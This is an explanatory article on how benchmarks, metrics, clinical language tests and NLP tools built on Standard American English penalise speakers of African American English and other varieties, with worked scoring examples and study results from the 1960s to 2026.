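# Dialect bias in benchmarks and quality metrics: how scoring built on a standard variety penalises other varieties

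## What a standard variety is, and how a score can depend on it

Dialect bias in language evaluation is a difference in score between equally good texts that comes from the variety of the language each text is in. A variety is any form of a language that a group of speakers shares, such as Yorkshire English, Indian English or the English of American newspapers. Developers compare translation software, speech recognisers and chatbots using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an answer key or scoring rule. They also use metrics, which are rules or models that turn an output into a quality score. Many metrics compare the output with a reference, a text that a person wrote as an example of a good answer. Most of this material is in the standard variety of each language, so a form that is regular in another variety can count as a mistake.

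The standard variety is the one codified in grammars and dictionaries and expected in schools, offices and publishing. The other varieties are dialects. A dialect feature is a regular form in a dialect's grammar, vocabulary, spelling or sound that the standard lacks or that its grammar books treat as incorrect. Much of the research concerns two American varieties, African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). AAE, also called African American Vernacular English or African American Language, is the rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. SAE is the standard variety of the United States and the one used in most English benchmarks.

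### How a variety becomes the standard

The usual account of standardisation comes from the linguist Einar Haugen, whose *Dialect, Language, Nation* (1966) divides it into selection, codification, elaboration and acceptance. A community selects one variety as its model. Scholars and printers codify it by fixing its spelling, grammar and vocabulary, ideally with one spelling for each word and one word for each meaning. Writers and officials elaborate it, adding what it needs for use in law, science and government. Enough people must also adopt it. Haugen wrote that picking one vernacular "means to favor the group of people speaking that variety", since they already know what everyone else must learn.

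There is no grammatical reason why one form becomes standard and another doesn't. English speakers use both "I saw it" and "I seen it", and Milroy (2007) points out in *The Ideology of the Standard Language* that "I seen it" would be correct today if the standard had happened to adopt it. Similarly, Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both "soap" and "sope", but "sope" is now a spelling error. The choice depends mostly on who uses the form. Milroy thinks the decisive group is people who make their living by communicating widely, such as lawyers, journalists and business people, more than the very rich.

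Schools then spread the standard. Children arrive already knowing the grammar of their home variety, and they learn to read and write in the standard. Many come to think of the standard as the language itself and of everything else as incorrect deviations from it. The people who later write test items, transcribe recordings or grade chatbot answers have had this schooling, whichever variety they grew up with.

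A standard variety is useful because people understand it over a wider area than they understand a local dialect. It is nearly uniform in print but never in speech, which is why Milroy calls it "an idea in the mind."

### Dialects have grammars

A French speaker who calls the capital of Britain "Londres" is speaking correct French, not making a mistake in English. Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, uses this example to distinguish an incorrect utterance in one language from a correct utterance in another, and argues that the same distinction holds between closely related varieties such as SAE and AAE. The argument depends on AAE having its own rules, which is an empirical matter. Two of AAE's best-studied features concern the verb "be".

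One is the null copula, the regular absence of "is" or "are", as in "they walking too fast". Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, studied recordings of six groups of boys and teenagers in Harlem, talking among friends, and of twenty working-class adults from the same area. The speakers said things like "We on tape" and "He fast in everything he do". Labov found that AAE can drop "is" or "are" wherever SAE can contract them, and nowhere else. SAE allows "he's fast", so AAE allows "he fast". No SAE speaker says "He's as nice as he says he's", and no AAE speaker in Labov's data said "He's as nice as he says he".

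AAE speakers also keep "was" and "were", and they kept "I'm" in well over 99% of Labov's cases. Pullum adds that a stressed or negated verb always remains, so "ain't" never disappears. Within these limits, dropping the verb is optional, and every AAE speaker Labov studied sometimes kept it.

Even the optional part has a pattern. Rickford (2015), in *AAVE in California*, gives counts for two speakers from an older California study. They left out the verb 65% of the time before a word ending in "-ing", 34% before an adjective and 20% before a noun phrase. Two speakers are a small sample, but Rickford finds the same ordering in other studies, and careless omission would be unlikely to depend on the grammar of the next word.

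The other feature is habitual "be", which marks an action or state that recurs. "He working" means that he is working now, while "He be working" means that he usually works, whether or not he is working now. In a survey chapter on AAE, the linguist Lisa Green glosses "Sue be at the grocery store" as "Sue is often at the grocery store". She also notes that "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE because pools are found in that position in one church after another. The same sentence about a single pool is ungrammatical because a pool stays where it is built, so its position is not a recurring state.

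Children of five or six already know the difference. UMass Amherst describes an experiment in which Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student there, showed children pictures of Sesame Street characters. Cookie Monster was sick in bed without any cookies, while Elmo stood nearby eating some. When Jackson asked, "Who be eating cookies?", white children tended to point to Elmo, while Black children chose Cookie Monster, who eats them habitually. When she asked who *is* eating cookies, the Black children chose Elmo, so they distinguished the two meanings.

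This description is incomplete, and linguists still disagree about how many rules govern this "be". Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* notes that linguists, including Labov, have also described non-habitual uses, such as for emphasis, and that research on them continues.

Features like these also occur outside the United States. In Indian English, "only" can follow a phrase to put focus on it. "We met in Chennai only" can mean that we met in Chennai rather than in some other city. A reader who knows just British or American usage may take it to mean that we met nowhere else, or may think the writer misplaced the word.

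The three features cause different problems for anyone who scores text. The null copula omits a word without changing the meaning. Habitual "be" expresses a meaning that SAE needs an adverb to convey, so an editor who "corrects" "he be working" to "he is working" changes what the sentence says. Focus "only" uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, so a scorer is more likely to misread it than to correct it.

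### Where a norm enters an evaluation

Suppose a system has to express the idea in Green's example, that Sue is often at the grocery store. The reference is "Sue is often at the grocery store". A very simple metric counts the words that the output and the reference share, doubles the count, and divides by the total number of words in both texts. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts.

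| Output | Words in output | Words shared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue is often at the grocery store | 7 | 7 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| Sue be at the grocery store | 6 | 5 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| Sue is never at the grocery store | 7 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

The first two outputs form a matched pair, two texts with the same meaning, one in the standard variety and one in a dialect. The last is a meaning-changing edit, a small change that alters what the sentence says, and it scores higher than the correct AAE sentence. If the reference is instead "Sue be at the grocery store", the AAE output rises to 1.00 and the SAE output drops to 0.77, the same score as the meaning-changing edit. The counting rule is the same both times, so the whole penalty comes from the choice of reference.

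Some dialect features lower the score less. The AAE sentence "they walking too fast" scores 0.89 against the reference "they are walking too fast", while the false "they are walking too slow" scores only 0.80. Metrics in practical use are more elaborate. They range from BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, to learned metrics, which are models trained on human ratings. But any metric that compares an output with a reference needs a source for that reference.

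A norm can enter a benchmark through its references, and before that through the choice of texts. If the designers collect newspaper articles and exam questions, dialect features will rarely occur in the benchmark, and a high score will not measure how well a system handles them.

An answer key can also reflect the norms of a standard variety. Jackson's picture could plausibly be used in a comprehension test that asks "Who be eating cookies?" and marks "Elmo" as correct. A child who knows AAE grammar would understand "be eating" as habitual, answer "Cookie Monster", and lose the point.

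A score can also depend on a standard variety through the instructions given to annotators, the people who label or grade outputs. In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) had people grade answers that language models wrote in several English dialects. The criteria included that an answer be "grammatically correct" and that it be in the dialect the prompt had specified. Given both criteria, graders who were native speakers could take "grammatically correct" to mean correct by the rules of that dialect. For a grader who speaks only SAE and has no dialect criterion, the same words would amount to an instruction to mark AAE down.

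Hiring speakers of the dialect as raters solves only part of the problem, because raters bring their own norms. Labov refused to rely on AAE speakers' opinions about which sentences were grammatical because such judgments tend to reflect the dominant variety more than the dialect under study. A rater who says "he be working" at home may still mark it wrong on a form. Raters may also disagree with each other. Li and de Wynter measured agreement among three native speakers per dialect, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and got 0.98 for AAE but 0.51 for Cornish English. Some of that disagreement is perhaps due to the lack of dictionaries and school grammars to settle what counts as good Cornish English, although Li and de Wynter attribute it more to the small number of speakers.

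Finally, a learned metric reproduces the norms in its training data. If raters gave lower marks to AAE, a model that predicts their marks will too. If the data contain no AAE, the model has to score it without having seen any examples. Very little AAE appears in the text collections that developers use to train language models. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite an estimate of between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents.

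Designers can build a score on a standard variety without intending to, and most would be surprised to hear that they had chosen a variety at all. Sociolinguists explain the surprise by standard language ideology, a term that goes back to James and Lesley Milroy. It is the belief that a language has one correct, uniform form and that departures from it are faults in the speaker. Milroy observes that people who hold this belief experience it as common sense. Rosina Lippi-Green applied the idea to the United States. Lippi-Green's chapter *The standard language myth* (1997) exam​ines how Merriam-Webster's dictionary defined Standard English by the usage of "the educated" without specifying who they were. The dictionary's pronunciation editor gathered evidence from radio and television, where most people, educated or not, seldom speak. People who accept such a standard see it as the absence of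 a dialect, much as people from Ohio may believe that they have no accent. A benchmark designer who sees it this way writes "grammatical" or "fluent" in the guidelines and sees no need to add "in SAE". The theory explains well why the norm goes unnoticed, but establishing that a particular metric is biased takes measurement.

### System failure and metric bias

A speech recogniser can score worse on AAE than on SAE because of system failure or metric bias. In system failure, the system handles the dialect badly and the score correctly reflects it. For example, a woman says "they walking too fast" and the software writes "they working too fast", which will mislead anyone who relies on the transcript. Metric bias is a difference in score, caused by variety, between texts that are equal in the quality the metric is meant to measure. For example, the software writes "they walking too fast", exactly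 what she said, but the human transcriber had tidied the reference into "they are walking too fast". Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, then counts one missing word. The two cases look alike in the results table because each has one word error.

Fixing a system failure means improving the system, for example by adding more AAE recordings to its training data. Fixing metric bias requires other references, other raters, clearer guidelines or a different metric. Engineers who mistake metric bias for system failure will train the system to satisfy the metric, and end up with a recogniser that inserts words nobody said, or a chatbot that never writes habitual "be" even for a user who asked for AAE. The opposite mistake leads them to excuse a product that does not work for the people who speak the dialect.

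Both can be present in the same score. As a rough model, let q be the true quality of the outputs in a variety and b the amount that the instrument adds or takes away because of the variety. The observed gap is then

(q for SAE − q for AAE) + (b for SAE − b for AAE).

A gap on a leaderboard could come from a bad system, an unfair metric, or any mixture of the two, and the score alone can't show which. This is true under any scoring formula, including those of real metrics, where the two effects may not simply add together.

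If two texts in a matched pair are equally good, the difference in q is zero and any gap in their scores comes from the metric. This test works only if the pair is truly matched. "He working" and "he is working" are a match, but "he be working" and "he is working" are not, so a metric that scores the second pair differently may be right to do so. The variety that the task calls for matters too, since an AAE sentence in a document that has to be in SAE fails a legitimate requirement.

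Another approach, which Li and de Wynter's results allow, is to have competent speakers judge the outputs first and then check the scoring method against their judgments. For Cornish English, native speakers accepted only 58% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.1 and 29% of those from GPT-5-mini, both models from 2025. A frequent complaint was that the model had answered in the wrong language, for example in Cornish, which is a Celtic language. Answering in the wrong language is plainly a failure of the system, even if the modest agreement among the raters makes the exact percentages uncertain.

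The results for AAE were quite different. Speakers accepted about 92% of the answers, averaged over four models. But when Li and de Wynter used Claude Opus 4.1 as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs), its verdict matched the speakers' only 75% of the time. Speakers rejected only about 8 answers in every 100, so of the roughly 25 disagreements, at least about 17 must have been answers that speakers accepted and the judge rejected. The judge's errors were therefore a larger problem for AAE than the quality of the answers. It is not yet clear whether the dialect caused those rejections, because the judge may reject good SAE answers just as often. Establishing metric bias would require the same judge's error rate on a matched set of SAE answers.

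## Language tests for children and second-language speakers, 1960s to 2000s

### The deficit debate

In the 1960s, poor Black children in American cities scored well below white children on language tests. Many psychologists concluded that the children had a language deficit, supposing that they heard too little speech at home and started school without the grammar they needed for learning. Carl Bereiter and Siegfried Engelmann, who ran a preschool programme in Illinois, took one of the strongest positions. Bereiter thought the speech of the four-year-olds there lacked logic, citing "They mine" as an example. That sentence has a null copula, meaning it omits "are", and adult speakers of African American English (AAE) say it too.

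In *The Logic of Nonstandard English*, Labov (1969) replied that the tests had measured how children react to a threatening situation. In a typical interview, an adult put an object in front of a boy and asked him to say everything he could about it. The boy was alone with a powerful stranger, and anything he said might count against him. He gave answers of a word or two, with long silences.

Labov's best-known evidence comes from interviews with Leon, an eight-year-old in Harlem who barely spoke to his interviewer, Clarence Robins. Robins was Black and had grown up in Harlem, so the interviewer's race could not explain the silence. On the next visit, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor, and raised subjects that children do not expect an adult to mention. The two boys then talked so eagerly that they competed to speak. This is only one case, but it shows that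 a near-silent interview can badly underestimate how much language a child has.

Labov also concluded that there was no basis for blaming poor school results on the grammar or sounds of any dialect. In a later book, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Labov on African-American English Vernacular*, he complained that the deficit theory blamed "imaginary defects of the child" and so drew attention away from what was really wrong with the schools. He also criticised the British sociologist Basil Bernstein, who had contrasted a "restricted" code with an "elaborated" one. Bolander and Watts (2009) argue that the two men's views may have been closer than readers assumed.

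Leon's case did not show whether AAE speakers, given a fair chance to speak, would do as well as other children on an actual test. Answering that required giving the same test in both AAE and the standard variety.

### Repeating sentences in two varieties

Joan Baratz's test in *A Bi-Dialectal Task for Determining Language Proficiency* (1969) had 30 sentences, 15 in Standard American English (SAE) and 15 in African American English (AAE), as Edwards (1981) notes in *Communication Skills in the Inner City*. Black and white children in the third and fifth grades repeated each sentence aloud, and Baratz scored the grammatical forms they used. One contrast was SAE "I asked if he did it" and AAE "I ask did he do it".

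Asking a child to repeat a sentence tests grammar as well as memory. A child who hears a fairly long sentence tends to remember its meaning and rebuild the wording, and the rebuilt sentence shows which grammar comes most easily to the child.

White children did better on certain Standard American English (SAE) forms, and Black children on certain African American English (AAE) forms. If the Black children had had weaker memories, poorer attention or less language in general, they should have done worse in both halves of the test. Treating their SAE errors as proof of a deficit would also mean finding a deficit in the white children, who made more errors in AAE.

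The pattern did not show that the Black children knew SAE as well as the white children did. Baratz thought the Black children did not command both varieties, and that AAE interfered with their learning of SAE. A test in SAE could therefore be a fair measure of how well a child knew SAE, but it was a poor measure of how well the child had learned to speak.

Hall and Freedle (1973), in *A Developmental Investigation of Standard and Nonstandard English*, repeated the experiment with 360 children aged five, eight and ten. They varied race and social class separately, so they could tell the two apart. They also recorded "translations", cases in which a child heard a form in one variety and gave back its equivalent in the other. The ten-year-olds' responses, as percentages of the forms they heard, were:

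| Group | SAE repeated in SAE | SAE turned into AAE | AAE repeated in AAE | AAE turned into SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, poor | 71.6 | 19.5 | 46.0 | 29.3 |
| Black, middle-class | 82.9 | 10.3 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| White, poor | 78.4 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| White, middle-class | 89.7 | 2.6 | 21.7 | 49.5 |

Among ten-year-olds, the middle-class white children led the poor Black children by 18.1 points on SAE sentences. A child who turns "he lives" into "he live" has understood the form and expressed it in another grammar. If such translations count as correct, the totals become 92.3% and 91.1%, and the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. Among eight-year-olds, the same change cuts the gap from 29.0 points to 13.1. The scoring rule therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference at ten and more than half of it at eight. The rest consists of forms that the children dropped or replaced with something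 else, and the reason is not clear from these figures.

Hall and Freedle made a related point about scoring by measuring improvement. If P₁ is the proportion correct at eight and P₂ the proportion at ten, the rate of improvement a is defined by

P₂ = P₁ + a(1 − P₁).

The parameter *a* is the share of the remaining errors that disappears in two years. For SAE sentences, it was nearly the same for Black children (0.497) and white children (0.489). Hall and Freedle took this as evidence of equal learning ability. That conclusion is a little strong, because the eight-year-olds and the ten-year-olds were different children, but the deficit theory gives no reason to expect such a close match.

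The crossed pattern also appeared in memory for stories. Hall, Cole and Reder (1977), in *Variations in Young Children's Use of Language*, describe an experiment in which each child heard four stories, some in SAE and some in AAE, with six pictures for each story. Edwards summarises the same team's 1975 account of such an experiment, with 16 Black children from a Harlem preschool and 16 white children from a nursery school in lower Manhattan. Each group remembered more of the stories told in its own variety, and Black children remembered AAE stories as well as white children remembered SAE stories.

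Hall and Freedle cite a 1969 study by Osser and colleagues in which low-income children made more repetition errors than middle-income white children, even after the researchers excluded errors due to known dialect differences. In Edwards's own experiment, 120 children aged eight to ten listened to descriptions and chose the matching picture. The children, including the AAE speakers, did better with SAE descriptions. By that age they had spent years listening to teachers. The poor Black children in Hall and Freedle's table also repeated SAE more accurately than AAE. An AAE version of a test is therefore not automatically fairer for an older child who speaks AAE.

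### What the Ann Arbor court decided

In 1977 fifteen Black children from a public housing project sued the school board of Ann Arbor, Michigan. They said, among other things, that the district had not checked whether a child's difficulties came from cultural, social or economic deprivation when it decided who needed special education. They also asked the court to stop the district from labelling them handicapped until it had tested them again. The judge refused, according to *Bias Suit Injunction Denied*, a newspaper report. He later dismissed every claim except one, which relied on a 1974 law requiring schools to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers".

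The eleven children still in the case won on that claim. In *Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School Children v. Ann Arbor School District*, Joiner (1979) accepted expert testimony that AAE is a distinct system with its own grammar and history. He found that the children and their teachers understood each other, so AAE was not a barrier in itself. It became one when teachers ignored it while teaching children to read SAE, because children who feel their speech is inferior may stop trying. He gave the school board thirty days to propose a plan to help the teachers recognise AAE and use that knowledge in reading lessons.

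Joiner's order covered only the plaintiffs' teachers at one school. It did not require anyone to teach in AAE, and the children had not asked for that. He called AAE a version of English, not a separate language. He found only that the teachers' lack of training "may be one of the causes" of the reading problems.

Joiner also did not rule that any test was biased. By the time of the decision, misclassification was no longer at issue, and he wrote that the district's procedures for classifying pupils had followed the law. The case supports the claim that schools must take a child's dialect into account in teaching, but it sets no precedent on how to score a test.

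### Crediting dialect forms in clinical tests

Speech-language pathologists test for specific language impairment, a lasting difficulty with language in a child whose hearing and nonverbal intelligence are normal. In English, one of its main signs is omitting endings and small verbs that mark tense and agreement, as in "he walk" for "he walked". African American English (AAE) allows many of the same omissions, so a typically developing child who speaks AAE can look impaired on a test designed for speakers of Standard American English.

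One remedy is to avoid the forms on which varieties differ. Harry Seymour, Thomas Roeper and Jill de Villiers built the Diagnostic Evaluation of Language Variation (DELV), published in the 2000s, on non-contrastive features, which work the same way in AAE and SAE. For example, a child who hears "Who ate what?" about a picture of several people eating should pair each person with a food, whichever variety the child speaks. A separate part of the DELV screening test uses contrastive features to find out how far the child's speech differs from SAE.

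The other remedy is modified scoring, in which the clinician keeps the existing test and gives credit for any response that fits the child's dialect. This is much cheaper than developing a new test, and it raises AAE speakers' scores. But if "he walk" always counts as correct, the test can no longer detect a child who says it because of an impairment.

Researchers have measured this problem using sensitivity, the proportion of impaired children a test identifies, and specificity, the proportion of typical children it clears. Hendricks and Adlof (2017), in *Language Assessment with Children Who Speak Nonmainstream Dialects*, scored a widely used American test, the Clinical Evaluation of Language Fundamentals, with and without modification. Oetting, Berry and colleagues (2019), in *Specific Language Impairment in African American English and Southern White English*, report the same test's accuracy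 for AAE speakers. They also scored their own test in three ways for 106 kindergartners in rural Louisiana, half of them impaired. Seventy of the children spoke AAE and 36 spoke Southern White English.

| Study | Scoring | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and Adlof | Only SAE forms correct | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Hendricks and Adlof | Dialect forms credited | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Oetting and colleagues | Only SAE forms correct | 0.81 | 0.68 |
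| Oetting and colleagues | Dialect forms credited | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Oetting and colleagues | Strategic scoring | 0.72 | 0.77 |

(The first two rows use a cut-off of one standard deviation below the average.)

The objection to modified scoring is right, although the balance of harms depends on how common the disorder is. In a group of 1,000 AAE-speaking children, 70 would be impaired at a rate close to a common estimate for kindergartners. With the accuracy in the first row, the test would wrongly flag about 484 typical children and miss 8 impaired ones. Crediting dialect forms would reduce the false alarms to about 344 but raise the misses to 26. Neither version is good enough to use alone, and whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs a needless referral against a missed disorder.

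Oetting and colleagues tried to improve on earlier methods with strategic scoring. Their test used short videos to elicit 64 verb forms. They credited any form that marked tense or agreement, including "drinked" and "the bears was". They excluded answers that did not call for the target form, and they counted omissions as unmarked even where AAE allows them. Because omission is optional in AAE, how often children mark these forms can still distinguish typical from impaired children. Typical AAE-speaking children marked 71% of the forms and impaired ones 43%. When every dialect form was credited, the gap shrank to 95% versus 91%.

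This works only if the clinician compares children who speak the same dialect. For irregular past-tense verbs, the best cut-off was 50% for AAE speakers and 71% for speakers of Southern White English. Typically developing AAE speakers averaged 66%, so the higher cut-off would have put many of them in the impaired group. As a precedent for separate cut-offs, *Marking of Tense and Agreement in Language Samples by Children*, a follow-up, points to two established tests for young children that have separate norms for boys and girls.

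Even with its own cut-off, the irregular-verb measure classified only 76% of AAE speakers correctly, compared with 89% of speakers of Southern White English. Clinicians often want at least 90%. Accuracy would probably be lower in a new sample, because Oetting and colleagues chose the cut-offs and measured accuracy on the same children.

An earlier task with these children suggests a more selective approach. The researchers asked them to repeat sentences and credited only three dialect forms, such as "was" for "were", whose use had depended on dialect in earlier work but had no consistent link with impairment. With this scoring, a single cut-off worked for both dialects, with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.86 for AAE speakers. Two forms that are equally grammatical in AAE can differ in whether they help to identify the disorder, so it is useful to assess each form separately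 on that basis.

Scoring rules can't remove a disadvantage that arises before the child answers. *Expressive and receptive language effects of African American English* gave 48 AAE-speaking second graders a sentence-repetition test in SAE. The children had more trouble with sentences containing the "-s" of "he walks", an ending largely absent from AAE, even when the scorer credited AAE responses. This fits Hall and Freedle's idea that a child must work harder to take in a sentence from a less familiar variety.

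It is also hard to know which children are really impaired. Oetting and colleagues divided their groups by DELV scores, so their accuracy figures partly measure agreement with the DELV. In *African American preschoolers' performance on norm-referenced language assessments*, a DELV screening test and the preschool version of the Clinical Evaluation of Language Fundamentals agreed very poorly on which children were at risk, with or without modified scoring. At least one test must misclassify many children, but low agreement alone does not show which.

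### Norms in international English tests

Tests for adults who speak English as an additional language face a different problem, because English has more than one standard variety. English has long been a language of government and education in Singapore and India, and educated people there use some forms that British and American grammar books reject. In *Issues of Validity in Tests of English as a World Language* (1993), Peter Lowenberg argued that international tests treated such forms as mistakes. The forms often involve prepositions, or nouns that can be plural in one variety but not in another.

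A test item might ask candidates to find the error in "The laboratory bought several new equipments", where the expected answer is the plural "equipments". A candidate from a place where educated people write "equipments" may see nothing wrong and lose the point, while a beginner who has memorised the American rule gains it. If the test is meant to measure command of English for use anywhere in the world, the item ranks these two people in the wrong order.

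Alan Davies, Liz Hamp-Lyons and Charlotte Kemp took up the dispute in *Whose Norms?* (2003) and asked how to tell an error from a regular form in a new variety. "Equipments" may be ordinary usage for one writer and a slip for another, and an examiner cannot tell which from the word alone. Evidence that educated speakers use the form consistently, and that local editors and teachers accept it, would help to decide. They also asked whether a test item suspected of bias actually causes difficulty for speakers of the variety, since many of them know the British or American rule and apply it in an examination.

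Whether a test should require one variety's usage also depends on its purpose. A firm hiring someone to edit American legal documents can reasonably ask for American usage, but a multinational company has much less reason to if it wants to know whether its staff in Singapore and Mumbai can work together. Lowenberg's argument is strongest where a publisher sells one test for both purposes without telling the buyer which variety's norms the test applies.

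### Differential item functioning

The standard statistical way to check whether an item causes trouble for a particular group is to test for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A lower average in one group is not enough to show DIF, because that group may know less of what the test measures. Analysts therefore compare people of the same ability, usually measured by total test score.

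The most common statistic is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted from medical research in the 1980s. The analyst sorts candidates into bands by total score. In band k, let A be the number of people in the reference group who answer the item correctly and B the number who answer it incorrectly. Let C and D be the same two numbers for the focal group, the one that the item may disadvantage, and let N be everyone in the band. Then

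α = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) ÷ Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ).

A value of 1 means that matched candidates do equally well. A value above 1 means that the item favours the reference group. Suppose the "equipments" item produces these results, with American candidates as the reference group and Singaporean candidates as the focal group:

| Total score | American: right (A) | American: wrong (B) | Singaporean: right (C) | Singaporean: wrong (D) | AD/N | BC/N |
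|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 18 | 8 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

The odds ratio is (18 + 9)/(8 + 4) = 2.25. Among people with similar totals, the Americans' odds of a right answer are more than twice as high. Most test developers would consider that a large difference and send the item for review. The reviewers still have to decide whether the item is unfair, because it could belong in a test of American legal editing.

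The method depends on the total score being fair. Suppose every item on the test cuts Singaporean candidates' odds of answering correctly by a factor of 2.25. If an American has a 90% chance on an item (odds of 9 to 1), an equally able Singaporean has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1). This happens on every item, so the Singaporean's total is lower too, and the analyst compares this person with less able Americans who have the same total. Those Americans also have about an 80% chance on the item. The odds ratio is therefore about 1 for every item, and the analyst finds no DIF even though every item is biased.

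Bias in half of the items can also be misleading. If the penalty is an odds ratio of 2.25 on those items and absent from the rest, the average penalty pulls down the total, and the analysis detects only departures from that average. The biased half will have odds ratios of roughly 1.5 and the fair half roughly 0.67, as if the fair items favoured Singaporeans. Analysts often remove suspect items from the total and match the candidates again, which works well when a few items are biased but can't recover a fair total when most are.

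An analyst needs evidence of ability from outside the test to detect a bias that all its items share. Baratz got this evidence from the AAE half of her sentences, and researchers who audit automatic metrics can get it from human ratings. A benchmark written entirely in SAE contains no such evidence, so comparing its items with one another can't show whether the whole benchmark disadvantages AAE speakers.

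## Grammar labels and text-quality classifiers since 2015

Researchers need African American English (AAE) sentences labelled with the correct answers to check text software for dialect bias, and hardly any existed in 2015. Developers trained grammar tools on newspaper text that linguists had labelled by hand, and usually tested them on more newspaper text. Twitter made a large amount of written AAE public, and researchers began to label some of it.

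### Tagging and parsing AAE tweets

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media* (Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) tested three taggers on American tweets with spellings that reflect African American English (AAE) pronunciation, such as "dat" for "that" and "skreet" for "street", and on tweets with the usual spellings of the same words. One professional annotator labelled 100 sentences of each kind. The Stanford tagger, trained on newswire, labelled 74.5% of words correctly in the ordinary tweets and 61.4% in the AAE ones. Two taggers adapted to Twitter had smaller gaps, 4.2 points for GATE and 0.4 for ARK.

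ARK's result suggests that informal spelling caused many of the errors. The sample also supports that explanation, since the researchers chose the tweets by their spelling rather than their grammar. Some errors were clear system failures, such as tagging "brotha" as an adverb. Whether others count as errors depends on the answer key. For example, the annotator labelled "witchu" ("with you") a preposition, but it also contains a pronoun, and a scheme with one label per word cannot record both.

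The true gap may be larger than these figures. Jørgensen and colleagues kept only tweets that langid.py, a popular language-identification program, had classed as English. A year later, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found that langid.py classes AAE tweets as non-English more often than other tweets, so the earlier sample probably excluded some of the hardest sentences.

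Blodgett, Green and O'Connor wanted to find AAE without searching for particular words. They matched 59.2 million tweets to the small census areas from which people had sent them, and fitted a statistical model with one set of word probabilities for each of four racial or ethnic groups. Each message has its own mixture θ of the four sets, which the model draws from

θ ~ Dirichlet(απ),

where π is the average racial make-up of the places the user tweets from and α, set to 10, controls how closely messages follow it. The census therefore gives a starting guess, and the words of a message can overrule it. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood with no words typical of the African American set gets a low AAE probability. The method produced 830,000 tweets from users whose language the model tied strongly to African American areas, and 7.3 million from users it tied to white areas.

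The model uses words and places but no rules of grammar. Habitual "be" before a verb was still about twelve times as common in the AAE group, so the model had identified a real dialect. Later researchers used the same model to look for AAE in web pages, where it works much less well.

Blodgett and colleagues used these two groups of tweets to test language identification. Langid.py classed 13.2% of the AAE tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned tweets. They read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had labelled non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. Classing AAE tweets as non-English is an error by the identifier, because AAE is English by any account. The error also affects later analysis, since an analyst studying the opinions of American Twitter users will often discard non-English tweets first.

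They then tested two parsers, programs that link each word to the word it depends on and label the link, for example as subject or object. They labelled links in 100 tweets from each group.

| Tool | Task | AAE tweets, % correct | Other tweets, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tagger | Parts of speech | 61.4 | 74.5 |
| GATE tagger | Parts of speech | 79.1 | 83.3 |
| ARK tagger | Parts of speech | 77.5 | 77.9 |
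| SyntaxNet | Parsing | 64.0 | 80.4 |
| CoreNLP | Parsing | 50.0 | 71.0 |

The parsing gaps are far larger than sampling error would explain, but the answer key was itself skewed towards SAE. The annotator worked with SyntaxNet's analysis on the screen and settled difficult cases by running the parser on short SAE sentences to see which labels it assigned. Where the parser's output clearly contradicted the written guidelines, the annotator typically followed the parser. This would tend to hide SyntaxNet's errors, and AAE tweets presumably had more of the difficult cases, so the real gap for SyntaxNet could be wider than 16 points.

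### Writing a key for AAE grammar

Whether a labelling scheme can describe AAE depends on decisions its designers made for other reasons. In the sentence "they are fast", many grammars treat "are" as the main word. Without it, the sentence has no main word and "they" has nothing to attach to. The scheme that Blodgett and colleagues used treats "fast" as the main word, with "they" attached as its subject and "are" attached as a copula. "They fast" therefore gets the same analysis without the copula link.

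Other features needed new rules, which Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) set out in *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*. They labelled 500 tweets, half of them AAE, and treated habitual "be", future "gone" ("we gone get") and completive "done" ("I done let") as auxiliary verbs, like "will" in SAE. They had more difficulty with "finna", which marks the immediate future and comes from "fixing to". Lisa Green describes it as a marker that stands before the verb, but they analysed it as a main verb to stay consistent with the existing SAE guidelines, which treat "want" in "want to leave" that way. An answer key written for AAE can therefore carry over an SAE analysis and penalise a parser that treats "finna" as an auxiliary, even though there is a good linguistic argument for doing so.

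On these tweets, nine versions of two newer parsers scored between 5.9 and 15.7 points lower on AAE. The most useful change was giving one parser part-of-speech labels from the ARK tagger instead of its own tagger. That raised its AAE scores by 7 to 9 points and hardly changed its other scores. Results for single features again pointed to spelling. The parser correctly attached 13 of 80 AAE spellings with its own tagger and 49 with ARK's. The improvement for null copulas was smaller, from 24 of 44 to 31.

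Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor also made artificial training sentences by deleting copulas from SAE text and inserting "done" and Twitter features such as hashtags. Together with word representations learned from tweets, these sentences raised the ARK version's score from 50.2 to 59.9 on AAE and from 56.1 to 68.1 on the other tweets, widening the gap from 5.9 to 8.2 points. Which parser is better depends on its use. Someone counting opinions by group may prefer equal error rates, while someone who needs to understand an AAE text wants the highest AAE score, regardless of the score on other tweets.

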